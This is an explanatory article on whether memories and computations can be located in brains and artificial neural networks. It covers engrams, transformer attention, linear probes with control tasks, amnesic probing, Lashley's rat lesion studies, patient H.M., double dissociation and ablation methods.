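# Localisation of memories and computations in artificial neural networks and brains

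## What would it mean for a memory or a computation to have a location?

Localisation is the attempt to find the part of a brain or artificial neural network that holds a particular memory or carries out a particular computation. According to *The memory engram*, the German biologist Richard Semon coined the subject's best-known word, "engram", in 1904 for the permanent change that a stimulus leaves in living tissue. His idea was broader than today's because it included heredity, which he regarded as a form of memory, according to *The Emergent Engram*. The psychologist Karl Lashley later made the word popular and, according to *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, tied it to a location. Neuroscientists now use it to mean the lasting physical change in a brain that carries a memory.

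The location of a file on an ordinary computer is its address, and anyone who knows the address can overwrite the file without changing its neighbours. *Content-addressable memories as a computing primitive for today's AI and beyond* (2026) notes that nobody has found a memory of this kind in the brain, where a context or an association triggers recall. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, fall between the two. They run on computers, so every number in them has an address. But training adjusts billions of those numbers together, and no programmer chose an address for the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

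### The parts of a brain and of a transformer

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other neurons and, if they are strong enough, fires, sending out a brief electrical pulse. The pulse acts on the next neuron across a junction called a synapse. Synapses differ in strength, and experience changes their strength. *Genetic Mechanisms of Experience-Dependent Neuronal Plasticity* (West, 2025) describes the classic case, long-term potentiation, in which bursts of stimulation leave a synapse stronger, often because the receiving cell moves more receptor molecules into its membrane. According to *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025), the dominant view is that long-term memory is stored mainly in patterns of synapses, although neural systems have other ways of keeping information.

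The hippocampus is a small curved structure deep in each temporal lobe, the part of the brain behind the temple. Lesion studies showed that it is essential for forming memories of events. In West's summary, these memories are later stored diffusely in the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, where local damage does not easily erase them. This later storage in the cortex has been harder to prove. Thompson and Krupa (1994), in *Organization of Memory Traces in the Mammalian Brain*, still called the cortex only the proposed repository and said that conclusive evidence was lacking.

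An artificial neural network is a long calculation described in vocabulary borrowed from the brain. Each artificial neuron multiplies the outputs of other neurons by weights, adds them up and passes the total through a simple function. The weights, which correspond roughly to synaptic strengths, are learned during training and in ordinary use stay fixed afterwards. The network computes the neurons' outputs, called activations, afresh for every input. Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the weights to a compiled computer program, which is complete and runs well but is very hard for a person to read.

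Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token position a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds the result of its computation back to them. Each position therefore carries a running sum, called the residual stream, and all later parts of the network take their input from it.

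Within a layer, attention heads copy information from one token position to another. In the notation of Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, a head computes a query q for the current token, plus a key kₙ and a value vₙ for each token it can draw on. Its output is a weighted average of the values:

output = Σ αₙvₙ, where αₙ is proportional to exp(q·kₙ/√D)

Here D is the length of the key vectors. The αₙ add up to 1, and the token whose key best matches the query contributes most. The other main part of a layer, the MLP block, works on each position separately. Researchers often describe it as a store of associations.

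Something that a language model "remembers" can exist in different forms. A fact learned in training is in the weights. A name the user typed a minute ago is in the context, the text that the model is currently processing. An intermediate result exists only as an activation at some layer and token position. *From Observation to Intervention* (Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these forms. It also warns that layers are steps within a single prediction, tokens are steps in the growing text, and neither matches a moment in a brain.

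### What an experimenter can reach

Brains and artificial neural networks both consist of many simple elements that act on one another through adjustable connections, but experimenters have far more access to the artificial networks. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an earlier essay by Olah, lists the advantages. An experimenter can record every neuron without noise, for as many inputs as she likes. She has the strength of each connection as well as the wiring diagram, whereas even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would leave the strengths unknown. She can switch a neuron off, restore it, and run the identical input again, and other researchers can do the same on an identical copy of the network. There are also fewer distinct neurons to study, because some artificial networks reuse the same weights across an image. The early layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network,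 have about 1,000 distinct neurons, while the first visual area of the human cortex has about 150 million neurons.

(All of this presupposes possession of the weights, which the companies behind the strongest commercial models do not release.)

Brain research falls short of this ideal to varying degrees. In rodents, experimenters can label the cells that were active during learning and later silence or reactivate them. In macaques and humans, Salehjahromi and colleagues observe, drugs and electrodes mostly disturb whole circuits. Yet they judge that nobody can delete one memory in any of these systems without changing related knowledge. If complete access to a network has not been enough, part of the difficulty must be in defining what a location is.

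### Two facts in four weights

A very small memory shows the problem. Suppose that a network must store two associations. Each has a key, the cue that should call it up, and a value, the answer that should come back. To store a pair, the network adds the product vkᵀ to a matrix of weights W. Gershman and colleagues trace this rule to early models of associative memory and point out that it is simple Hebbian learning, in which a connection grows when the neurons at both ends are active together. For two facts,

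W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ

If the keys are k₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and k₂ = (1, −1)/√2, and the values are v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), then the top row of W is (1, 1)/√2 and the bottom row is (1, −1)/√2. Recalling a fact means multiplying W by its key. Because the keys are perpendicular and of length 1, both facts are recalled exactly, with Wk₁ = v₁(k₁ᵀk₁) + v₂(k₂ᵀk₁) = v₁ and, in the same way, Wk₂ = v₂.

Now try to remove the first fact, either by setting the top-left weight to zero or by subtracting v₁k₁ᵀ from the matrix.

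| State of the matrix | Answer to k₁ | Answer to k₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Top-left weight set to zero | (½, 0) | (−½, 1) |
| v₁k₁ᵀ subtracted | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

Zeroing the weight leaves the first fact at half strength and introduces an error into the second. The two weights in the top row cancelled each other when the cue was k₂, so removing one leaves an error of −½ in the output. Subtracting v₁k₁ᵀ instead removes the first fact entirely and leaves the second exact.

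The first fact has an address here only because of the values chosen for this example. v₁k₁ᵀ fills the top row and nothing else, so wiping that row is the same operation as the subtraction. If v₁ were (1, 1)/√2 and v₂ were (1, −1)/√2 instead, each fact would contribute either ½ or −½ to all four weights, and W would be the identity matrix. Two of its weights would be exactly zero although both facts contributed to them. Subtraction would still remove either fact exactly, but nobody could find either one by inspecting weights one at a time.

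So the first fact is spread over the weights, but it becomes a single number in one corner of the matrix if we describe each input by how much of k₁ and k₂ it contains, and each output by how much of v₁ and v₂ it contains. Choosing these coordinates requires knowing the key and the value. It also helps that the keys are perpendicular. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so a third fact would have to overlap with the others. Language models overlap their directions on a large scale, which is called superposition.

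### Local and distributed representation

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, gave the standard account of the difference between local and distributed representations. In a local representation, one computing element stands for one entity. In a distributed representation, a pattern over many elements stands for each entity, and each element takes part in many patterns. On their account, an inactive pattern exists nowhere, but the network can re-create it because the connection strengths have changed. They concluded that one cannot point to the place where a particular item is stored, because each connection helps to store many patterns. The matrix above suggests that a suitable change of coordinates may still isolate the item, even though one cannot point to it among the connections.

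In a network with distributed storage, learning one fact also affects predictions about similar things. A network taught that chimpanzees like onions becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions, because its patterns for the two apes overlap. This overlap allows the network to generalise, but it also causes interference between facts. Perpendicular patterns would prevent both. When someone tries to remove a single fact, some of the damage to neighbouring facts therefore comes from the same overlap that allows generalisation.

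Hinton and colleagues saw no conflict between distributed representations and the evidence that brain regions specialise. Different modules could handle mental images and sentence structure, with distributed patterns inside each one. They described this arrangement as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". An ability can therefore depend on one brain region even if no single neuron in that brain holds a given memory.

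### Reading, disturbing and rewriting

Much of the disagreement over whether knowledge has a location comes from people using the same word for different findings. Here, a *unit* is whatever a study treats as a possible location, such as a neuron, a synapse, a weight, a layer or a brain region.

Representational localisation means that an observer can read the information from a small set of units better than from comparable sets. In an artificial network, the usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from activations. Neuroscientists do the same with brain recordings and call the classifier a decoder. The comparison with other sets matters because the same information can often be read from many of them. The network or brain may also not use the information that an observer can read. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and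 colleagues, 2026) cites work on human vision in which an object's category could be decoded across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised what they saw.

A memory or computation is causally localised in a small set of units if intervening on them changes the behaviour in question and little else. Switching off part of a network (ablation) corresponds to a lesion or to temporary silencing in an animal. In the matrix, the top-left weight meets only half of this definition, because the second fact depends on it as well as the first. Even a clean result can show that a component matters without showing what it does, a distinction made by Hu and colleagues.

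Editable localisation requires that a lasting change confined to a small set of weights or synapses alter the memory and little else. The best place to edit may not be the place where an intervention had the largest effect. Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that they could edit facts in a language model at layers other than those the causal method had picked out. The evidence for editable localisation in brains is thin. Salehjahromi and colleagues rate lasting, targeted change to a single association as partly achieved in rodents and not yet demonstrated in macaques or humans.

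None of these findings implies another, so a claim about location needs to specify its target, the type of unit, how many units the experimenter may use, and the method of measurement. A target such as "the fact that Paris is the capital of France" has to be turned into a set of questions, and the units that matter for one wording may not matter for another. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, argue that the assumption of a few fixed neurons per fact may be too rigid. The type of unit matters because the same fact can be scattered across weights but compact along a direction. The number of units matters too, and "one layer" is an imprecise limit because a layer of a large model can hold hundreds of millions of weights. As for the method, Hu and colleagues note that results from activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another input, vary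 with how the experimenter corrupts the input and scores the output.

### Stored, accessed, expressed

A memory can fail to affect behaviour for reasons unrelated to where it is stored. *An “Engram-Centric” Approach to Transient Global Amnesia (TGA) and Other Acute-Onset Amnesias* explains that Semon had separate words for laying down an engram ("engraphy") and recalling it ("ecphory"). We must also consider expression, the route from a recalled memory to behaviour.

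Thompson and Krupa worked out how to tell whether a brain region stores a simple memory or only helps express it. A rabbit hears a tone and then receives a puff of air at the eye, and after enough repetitions it blinks at the tone. A very small lesion in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, permanently abolishes the learned blink but leaves the reflex blink to the puff intact. The lesioned spot is therefore necessary for the learned blink, but it could be the store or just part of the path to the eyelid. To distinguish these, they temporarily inactivated a region during training. The animal shows no learning while the region is off. If it then has to learn from scratch once the region recovers, the region is either the store or an unavoidable route into it. If it blinks correctly from the first trial, the memory formed somewhere else and the region lies downstream.

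Krupa and Thompson (1995), in *Inactivation of the superior cerebellar peduncle blocks expression but not acquisition*, temporarily inactivated a bundle of fibres that carries signals out of the cerebellum. This blocked the learned blink but not the learning itself. A permanent lesion there would have abolished the blink for good, so it would have looked like the destruction of a memory.

Access to a memory is harder to isolate, and may have its own location. Gershman and colleagues propose that the hippocampus stores something like keys, used to find memories, while the cortex stores values, the content of those memories. On that view, "where is the memory?" has two correct answers. As support, they cite an experiment by Berens and colleagues on memory for pairs of words and locations. Over time, people recalled fewer of the locations, but those they did recall were as precise as before.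 This fits a failure to find intact memories better than a gradual fading of the memories, although it does not by itself show where the keys or values are stored.

Language models have a similar gap. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to the missing answer, and as known if the model could also answer four questions about it without the passage, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, since encoding required success on only one of two tasks, while knowledge required success on all four questions. But in multiple-choice tests the models did no worse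 on reverse questions than on direct ones, which is hard to explain if the facts were missing. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the models could not recall directly. A wrong answer is thus weak evidence that a fact is absent from the weights, and an intervention that makes a model give wrong answers may only have blocked recall of the fact without erasing it.

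## What does it show when information can be read out of a part?

Because a model can fail to recall a fact that it holds, researchers often set its answers aside and look for the information in its activations. The usual tool is a linear probe. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer distinguishes nouns from verbs. She runs a few thousand annotated sentences through the network and saves the layer's activation vector h for each noun and verb. She then looks for a list of weights w and a constant b that make

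p(noun) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

close to 1 for the nouns and close to 0 for the verbs. Only w and b change during this training, and the network stays as it was. Finally she measures the probe's accuracy on held-out sentences, which played no part in the training. Without this step the result would mean little, because a probe with thousands of adjustable weights can fit its training examples by coincidence.

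The probe's weights are a poor guide to where the information is. For example, two neurons might have activations n + s and n, where s is +1 for a noun and −1 for a verb, and n varies widely from word to word but is unrelated to grammar. The first neuron alone predicts s poorly because n varies much more than s does, and the second contains no information about s. But subtracting the second from the first gives s exactly. A good probe will therefore give the two neurons weights of equal size and opposite sign, so judging location by the size of the weights would wrongly suggest that both neurons hold the information equally.

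Neuroscientists follow the same procedure with brain scans. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels, and the pattern over many voxels takes the place of h. In *The Spatiotemporal Neural Dynamics of Object Recognition*, the experimenters trained linear classifiers to tell two objects apart. They trained on three scanning runs, tested on the fourth, and rotated which run was held out. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. To find out where the information was, they repeated the analysis for chosen regions and for a small "searchlight" moved across the brain. To find out when it appeared, they did the same at successive moments with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records magnetic fields outside the head.

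The brain area where a decoder is most accurate can be a poor candidate for the area that performs the computation being studied. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, decoders could identify which picture a person was looking at from activity in large parts of the visual system. Accuracy peaked in early visual cortex, at 80% in two participants. But early visual cortex responds to edges and contrast, and the same pictures were shown repeatedly, so a decoder could succeed from the layout of light and dark without any sign that the person had recognised the object.

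### Has the probe learned the task itself?

If a layer preserves the identity of every word, a probe can learn which words are usually nouns and score well even if the network computes nothing about grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk by also training probes on a meaningless task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random grammatical tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Nothing in the network could correspond to these tags, so a probe could learn them only by memorising each word's tag. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones.

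They tested ELMo, a language model from 2018, on English text with 45 different tags.

| Activations from | Type of probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

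The neural-network probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and memorised very well. It also made mistakes such as labelling the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe itself combined two separate cues, the final *s* and the word's status as a name. Cutting its hidden layer to ten neurons raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

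The comparison between layers matters more for locating grammar in the network. Probes on the first layer are slightly more accurate than probes on the second, but those on the second are clearly more selective, perhaps because word identity is harder to read there and the probe has to rely on something else. Judging by accuracy alone, training would also seem to have added almost nothing to the second layer, since probes on an untrained network do nearly as well.

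*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task always gives "love" the same tag, although the word can be a noun or a verb in real English. The best solution to the control, the paper argues, is therefore pure memorisation, which looks little like language. If a probe fails the control, that rules out only memorisation, and the probe could still be getting the right answers for another wrong reason. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. That seems too strong, because any other property that tends to accompany the target could produce the same score.

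Researchers can design a control to test a particular rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when patched in. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. This shuffling preserves each position's success rate, so a control probe can still score by detecting position, and the real probe can beat it only by telling successes from failures at the same position. Probes are scored by the probability that they rank a successful activation above a failed one, which is 0.5 for guessing. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled-label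 control, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B, two small language models.

### Better than which other part?

Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present. Representational localisation also requires a fair comparison with other units, using sets of equal size. If a researcher searches a thousand places and reports only the best one, the result may be misleading, because one of them will look good by luck.

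*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) addressed both problems in a study of Mistral-7B, a language model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads. The study covered 169 demographic groups, such as Democrats aged 18–29. Robbani measured how far apart the groups were in their answers to real opinion surveys and in their activations at 1,089 places in the model, then correlated the two sets of distances. If the data were pure noise, the best of 1,024 heads would reach a correlation of about 0.34–0.46. For groups defined by religion and party, the best head reached 0.60, which dropped to 0.50–0.52 when Robbani chose the head on one part of the data and scored it on another.

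A head's output has 128 numbers and the residual stream has 4,096, so Robbani also tried 1,024 random projections of the residual stream, each with 128 numbers. With the same correction applied to all three families, the religion-and-party figures were 0.44 for heads, 0.17 for the residual stream and 0.18 for the random projections. The smaller size of the heads' output therefore did not explain their advantage for these groups. For groups defined by education and income, the figures were 0.54, 0.51 and 0.49, so it made little difference which family was used.

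Sparse probing limits a probe to k neurons, starting with one, and measures how fast accuracy rises as k grows. If a probe on one neuron is nearly as accurate as a probe on the whole layer, the information is compact when activity is described neuron by neuron. If accuracy climbs slowly over hundreds of neurons, the information is spread across them, though it may still lie along a single direction in activation space. Gurnee and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, applied this method to more than 100 properties in seven language models and found both patterns, depending on the property, the layer and the size of the model.

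### Information that is readable in many places

Brain decoding became popular partly because researchers could use it to find information outside the areas that responded most. Haxby and colleagues (2001), in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, scanned people who were looking at faces, cats and several kinds of man-made object. Each category produced its own pattern of activity on the underside of the temporal lobe. They could still identify a category after leaving out the areas that responded most strongly to it, and they could use activity in an area that responded most to one category to tell the others apart. Hu and colleagues count this among the studies that moved attention from single neurons to whole populations.

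Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, studied individual neurons in the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. Many of these neurons respond to mixtures of several aspects of a task. A decoder could still recover those aspects from the population after the experimenters excluded the neurons that were individually selective for them. Finding a neuron that tracks some aspect of a task is therefore no evidence that the rest of the population lacks information about it.

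The International Brain Laboratory, a consortium, has since recorded neurons in almost every part of the mouse brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories, made with 699 needle-like electrode arrays. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had to turn a wheel to bring it to the centre. The main analyses used 62,857 well-isolated neurons in 201 regions.

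A decoder could tell which side the patch was on using activity from many brain regions, including parts of the hindbrain, in the first 100 milliseconds after the patch appeared. This overstates how widely the brain represents the stimulus. The mice chose correctly on 81.4% of trials, so a region that reflected only the choice would still reveal the patch's side about four times in five. When Meshulam and colleagues tested single neurons while holding choice and other variables constant, fewer regions passed, and only 0.5% of neurons responded differently depending on the side. But that test could miss weak signals spread over many neurons.

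A decoder could predict the mouse's choice from neural activity in the last 100 milliseconds before the wheel moved, and it worked in more regions than the stimulus decoder did. It worked best in the hindbrain, thalamus, midbrain, hypothalamus and cerebellum, but it also worked in the primary visual cortex. Activity correlated with the coming movement almost everywhere. Because the choice could be decoded from so many regions, decoding it from any one of them does little to show where the decision is made. Meshulam and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which silencing regions that seemed to accumulate evidence for a decision sometimes had little effect on behaviour.

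### From readable to used

Experimenters can test whether the information a decoder reads is related to the subject's behaviour. A linear decoder draws a boundary between, say, animals and objects, and some pictures fall further from it than others. If the brain relies on something like that boundary, people should categorise the distant pictures faster. *Emerging Object Representations in the Visual System Predict Reaction Times for Categorization* (Ritchie, Tovar and Carlson, 2015) found this link in MEG recordings. *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour* (Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson, 2018), the study of human vision mentioned earlier, tested for it with fMRI and found that only some of the decodable signals predicted behaviour. The link was strongest in the anterior ventral temporal cortex, towards the front of the region that Haxby and colleagues had studied.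 Such a link is better evidence that the brain uses the information than decoding alone, but it is still a correlation, and an area could show it by receiving a copy of a signal that the brain uses elsewhere.

In artificial networks, experimenters can control what information a task requires. Ravichander and colleagues (2021), whose work Hu and colleagues cite, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another and found that probes could read out linguistic properties the task did not require. The models' initial word vectors already contained some of this information. Training adjusts weights to improve the output, so information that doesn't make the output worse can stay in the activations indefinitely.

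Elazar and colleagues (2021) turned the probe into an intervention, which they called amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech and removed the direction it used from every activation:

h′ = h − ((w·h)/(w·w)) w

They then trained a fresh probe on what remained, removed its direction as well, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing. They passed the altered activations through the rest of the network. If the model's word predictions got worse, the model had presumably been using the property. According to Hu and colleagues' summary, probing accuracy did not reliably indicate how much the information mattered for the model's behaviour.

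The two neurons from the start of the section show why this takes several rounds and why it can remove other information too. The first probe has w = (1, −1), and removing that direction turns (n + s, n) into (n + s/2, n + s/2). Half of the signal survives, mixed with the background. Removing the remaining direction eliminates s, but it also eliminates n, which the model may have needed for something else. (Subtracting s from the first neuron would have left n untouched, but projection cannot do that.) Elazar and colleagues therefore compared each result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. Even when no linear probe can detect the property, a later layer might recover it from a nonlinear pattern.

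Robbani's study found an unusually wide gap between what a probe could read from the model and what the model used. A probe on a single attention head came 21–31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers did, although it recovered almost nothing of how the groups ranked on individual questions. Swapping the whole demographic identity in the prompt changed the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error. Activation patching found one clear causal pathway, but for a type of group whose arrangement inside the model was among the worst matches to the surveys. The type with the best match showed no causal effect that remained significant after correction for the number of layers searched.

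Sharma and Le (2026), in *Encoding Without Influence*, found a similar mismatch between layers. They measured where language models represented demographic information, then patched, steered and ablated the models to see where that information affected behaviour. It was strongly represented in early layers, but most of its measurable influence came from later ones, so the most readable layer would have been the wrong place to intervene.

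Probing and patching results do sometimes agree. *It's How You Ask* (2026) examines how gender-associated features of a prompt's wording affect a model's output. Probes could read these features from layer 1 onwards, with a peak at layer 5, and patching had its largest effects in layers 0 to 7. However, the patching result does not single out a location, because the effect was nearly as large in a much later layer. The average shift in the output, measured as a divergence between probability distributions, was about 6.5 in the early layers and 5.4 at layer 22.

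### From readable to stored

Probes and decoders read activity, but lasting memories are stored in weights or synapses, so information can be readable in a part that doesn't store it. In a transformer, an attention head can copy a retrieved fact to another token position, and a probe will find the fact there even though the weights that supplied it are in earlier layers. In the rabbit experiments described earlier, a decoder reading the fibres that leave the cerebellum would presumably detect the learned blink very well, although the animal can learn the blink while those fibres are blocked.

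The fact may even be stored in the probe rather than in the layer. Suppose a probe learns to name a country from a layer's activations for its capital city. If "Paris" was among the training examples, the layer may supply only the identity of the word, and the probe's weights may hold the association with France. Testing the probe on capitals it never saw in training would expose this, but new sentences about Paris would not.

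Decoding is much better evidence about what information is available, and roughly when. Meshulam and colleagues say that a decoder estimates what downstream neurons could determine from the activity. In a transformer, no layer can contain more information about the input text than the text itself, so a probe's success at a late layer shows only that the information is now in a form that a simple weighted sum can read. If the same probe fails on earlier layers and on an untrained network, the trained layers in between helped put the information into that form.

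Timing can also help rule out a region as the source of a signal. In the mouse recordings, Meshulam and colleagues measured how long the difference in activity between left and right patches took to reach 70% of its maximum. It took about 34 milliseconds in the visual thalamus, 42 in the primary visual cortex, and 100–120 in several midbrain and hindbrain areas. These later areas are therefore unlikely to have supplied the early signal in the visual cortex, although electrodes sample only a small fraction of a region's neurons and could have missed an earlier response.

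## What does it show when damage to a part destroys an ability?

A decoder shows what an observer can learn from a brain region, but an experimenter has to remove the region to find out whether the animal needs it. Karl Lashley did this with rats, and in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning* he and Wiley set out to collect many more cases than earlier studies had. They destroyed part of the cortex in 127 rats and then trained each one in a maze with 4, 8, 12 or 16 blind alleys. Contacts in the floor counted the errors. Training stopped after ten perfect runs in a row or after 150 runs. They later worked out from slices of each brain how much cortex was missing, without looking at that rat's maze record.

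The more cortex a rat had lost, the more errors it made. The rank correlation averaged 0.72, and even rats that had lost less than a tenth of their cortex made about 50% more errors than intact rats. Lashley called this *mass action*, meaning that the loss depends on how much tissue is gone. His companion principle, *equipotentiality*, was that one area can take over the function of another, so the location of the damage matters little. Lashley concluded in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior* (1930) that memory is "a property of the total mass of tissue".

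A correlation with lesion size also has less radical explanations. Suppose that a maze habit depends on a thousand specialised cells scattered evenly over the cortex. A lesion that removes 30% of the cortex will then remove about 300 of them wherever it falls. Lashley mentioned this possibility in the same essay. Rats can also use sight, touch and smell in a maze, and a larger lesion is likely to damage more of these senses. Individual rats could also perform very differently even when their lesions were the same size. Two rats in the longest maze had each lost 29.4% of their cortex, but after the first run one made 501 errors and the other 7,163.

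Location did matter for some tasks. Lashley and Wiley's review of earlier experiments reports no relation between lesion size and the ability to see patterns, which seemed to depend on a critical area. The review also shows that the timing of the damage can greatly change the result. Lesion size hardly predicted how long rats took to learn to tell light from dark after an operation on the visual cortex (a correlation of 0.08), but it predicted their loss well if they had learned the task before the operation (0.72). An experimenter who tested only new learning would have concluded that the visual cortex had nothing to do with the habit.

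Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, reanalysed Lashley's published records of rats that had learned a maze before surgery. Lashley had reported that lesions of less than 15% rarely did serious harm. Thomas grouped the 13 rats with lesions of 11.6–14.9% by the location of the damage. The nine with damage to the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, made significantly more errors after surgery, whether the damage extended into the occipital cortex (five rats) or into other areas (four), while the four with little or no parietal damage did not. Four rats are too few to show that the other areas were unimportant, and five rats with smaller lesions in the same region had no deficit, so lesion size also had some effect. But these records only weakly support the claim that all areas were equivalent.

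### Patient H.M.

The most famous lesion in the study of memory is that of H.M., a 29-year-old motor winder whose epileptic seizures had become more frequent despite heavy medication. The surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. *Loss of recent memory after bilateral hippocampal lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reported tests of nine patients, eight of them psychiatric patients, who had undergone such operations one and a half to four years earlier.

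The patients had a lasting loss of recent memory if the surgery reached far enough back to damage the hippocampus and the neighbouring cortex on both sides, but not otherwise. The loss was worst in H.M. and one other patient, who both had tissue removed as far as 8 cm from the tips of the temporal lobes. So the amount of tissue removed mattered here too, but within a particular region.

According to *Memory and the Medial Temporal Lobe*, H.M. had dense amnesia for everything after his operation but intact memory for events more than 19 months before it. The tissue he lost therefore could not have been the only store of those older memories. His amnesia for the 19 months before the operation may mean that those memories still depended on the hippocampus, but his seizures had been getting worse, so some of them may never have formed properly.

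The surgery also removed more than the hippocampus. Scoville and Milner recognised that damage to nearby structures such as the amygdala might have contributed to the amnesia. In later patients, a loss of blood supply damaged only the hippocampus. They too had trouble forming new memories, but their amnesia was milder than H.M.'s, so his amnesia cannot all be attributed to the loss of the hippocampus.

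### Double dissociation

If damage impairs one task and spares another, the impaired task may have been harder. In Lashley's 1929 experiments, the difficulty of mazes with one, three and eight blind alleys was in the ratio 1 to 2.2 to 6.5 for intact rats and 1 to 3.5 to 20.6 for rats with cortical lesions. General damage had hurt performance in the hardest maze far more than in the easiest. This could be mistaken for damage to a part specialised for hard mazes.

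Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to part A impairs task 1 but not task 2, while damage to part B does the reverse. A difference in difficulty alone cannot explain this pattern, because task 1 would have to be both harder and easier than task 2. But the pattern does not by itself show that A is a module for task 1 and B a module for task 2.

That doesn't follow. Suppose that both parts send signals to both tasks, and that a task succeeds if it receives a total of at least 3:

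| State of the system | Signal to task 1 (3 from A, 2 from B) | Signal to task 2 (2 from A, 3 from B) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5, succeeds | 5, succeeds |
| A removed | 2, fails | 3, succeeds |
| B removed | 3, succeeds | 2, fails |

This is a perfect double dissociation, although each part provides 40% of the signal for the task that seems not to need it. The result does establish that the two parts differ in what they contribute.

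In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), the psychologist David Plaut lesioned a trained network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings. Some lesions impaired its reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, and others did the opposite, although the network had no separate component for either kind of word. Concrete words had richer meanings in this network and relied more on connections that cleaned up an imprecise meaning, so damage to those connections impaired the reading of concrete words more. Plaut's analysis built on his earlier study with Tim Shallice, which Roll, Kries and colleagues cite in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) as showing that graded damage can produce opposite deficits without modules.

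Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000) simulated damage to a network based on the known connections between the thalamus and the cortex, and followed the loss of activity as it spread. They found that using any of the conventional ways to infer a region's function from the effects of a lesion, including double dissociation, readily led to functions being assigned to the wrong places. They proposed combining lesion results with knowledge of the connections and an explicit model of how the parts interact.

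### Removing part of an artificial network

According to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025), the computer scientist Allen Newell introduced the term "ablation" for technical systems. He proposed removing components one at a time to see what each contributed. In machine learning, however, the word often means leaving a component out, training the network again and comparing the results. This tests whether a network can learn to manage without the component, whereas removing it from an already trained network tests whether that network depends on it.

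Damaging a part after training can have a very different effect from leaving it out before training. The designers of DETR, a transformer that finds and names objects in pictures, found that training it without any encoder blocks lowered its average precision by 3.9 percentage points. Hütten and colleagues instead set half of the weights in the encoder's attention projections to zero after training. The model's score for naming objects fell by 29 points and its score for locating them fell by 39. The scoring methods differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the network clearly depends more on the encoder once it has learned to use it.

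Damage can also improve performance. Zeroing 30% of the weights in one block's cross-attention, which passes image information to the decoder, raised DETR's score for naming objects by as much as 1.3 points but generally made it worse at locating them. Whether a part helps or hinders can therefore depend on which ability the experimenter measures.

An experimenter who wants to remove an activation has to put something in its place:

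- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs.
- Resampling, or counterfactual ablation, takes the value from another input, often one chosen to differ only in the property under study.

Setting a neuron's activation to zero often gives the network a value it would not normally encounter. If a neuron's activation is always between 9 and 11, later layers have adjusted to a steady input of about 10, and the information is in the small variations. Setting the neuron to zero removes both the information and the steady input, and losing the steady input may be enough to make the output collapse. Mean ablation would keep the input at 10 and remove only the variation.

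The mean can be unnatural too. If an activation is always +1 for singular nouns and −1 for plural ones, its average may be close to zero, a value it never takes. A counterfactual value avoids this because the network produced it on another input, though it may still form an unfamiliar combination with activations from the original input.

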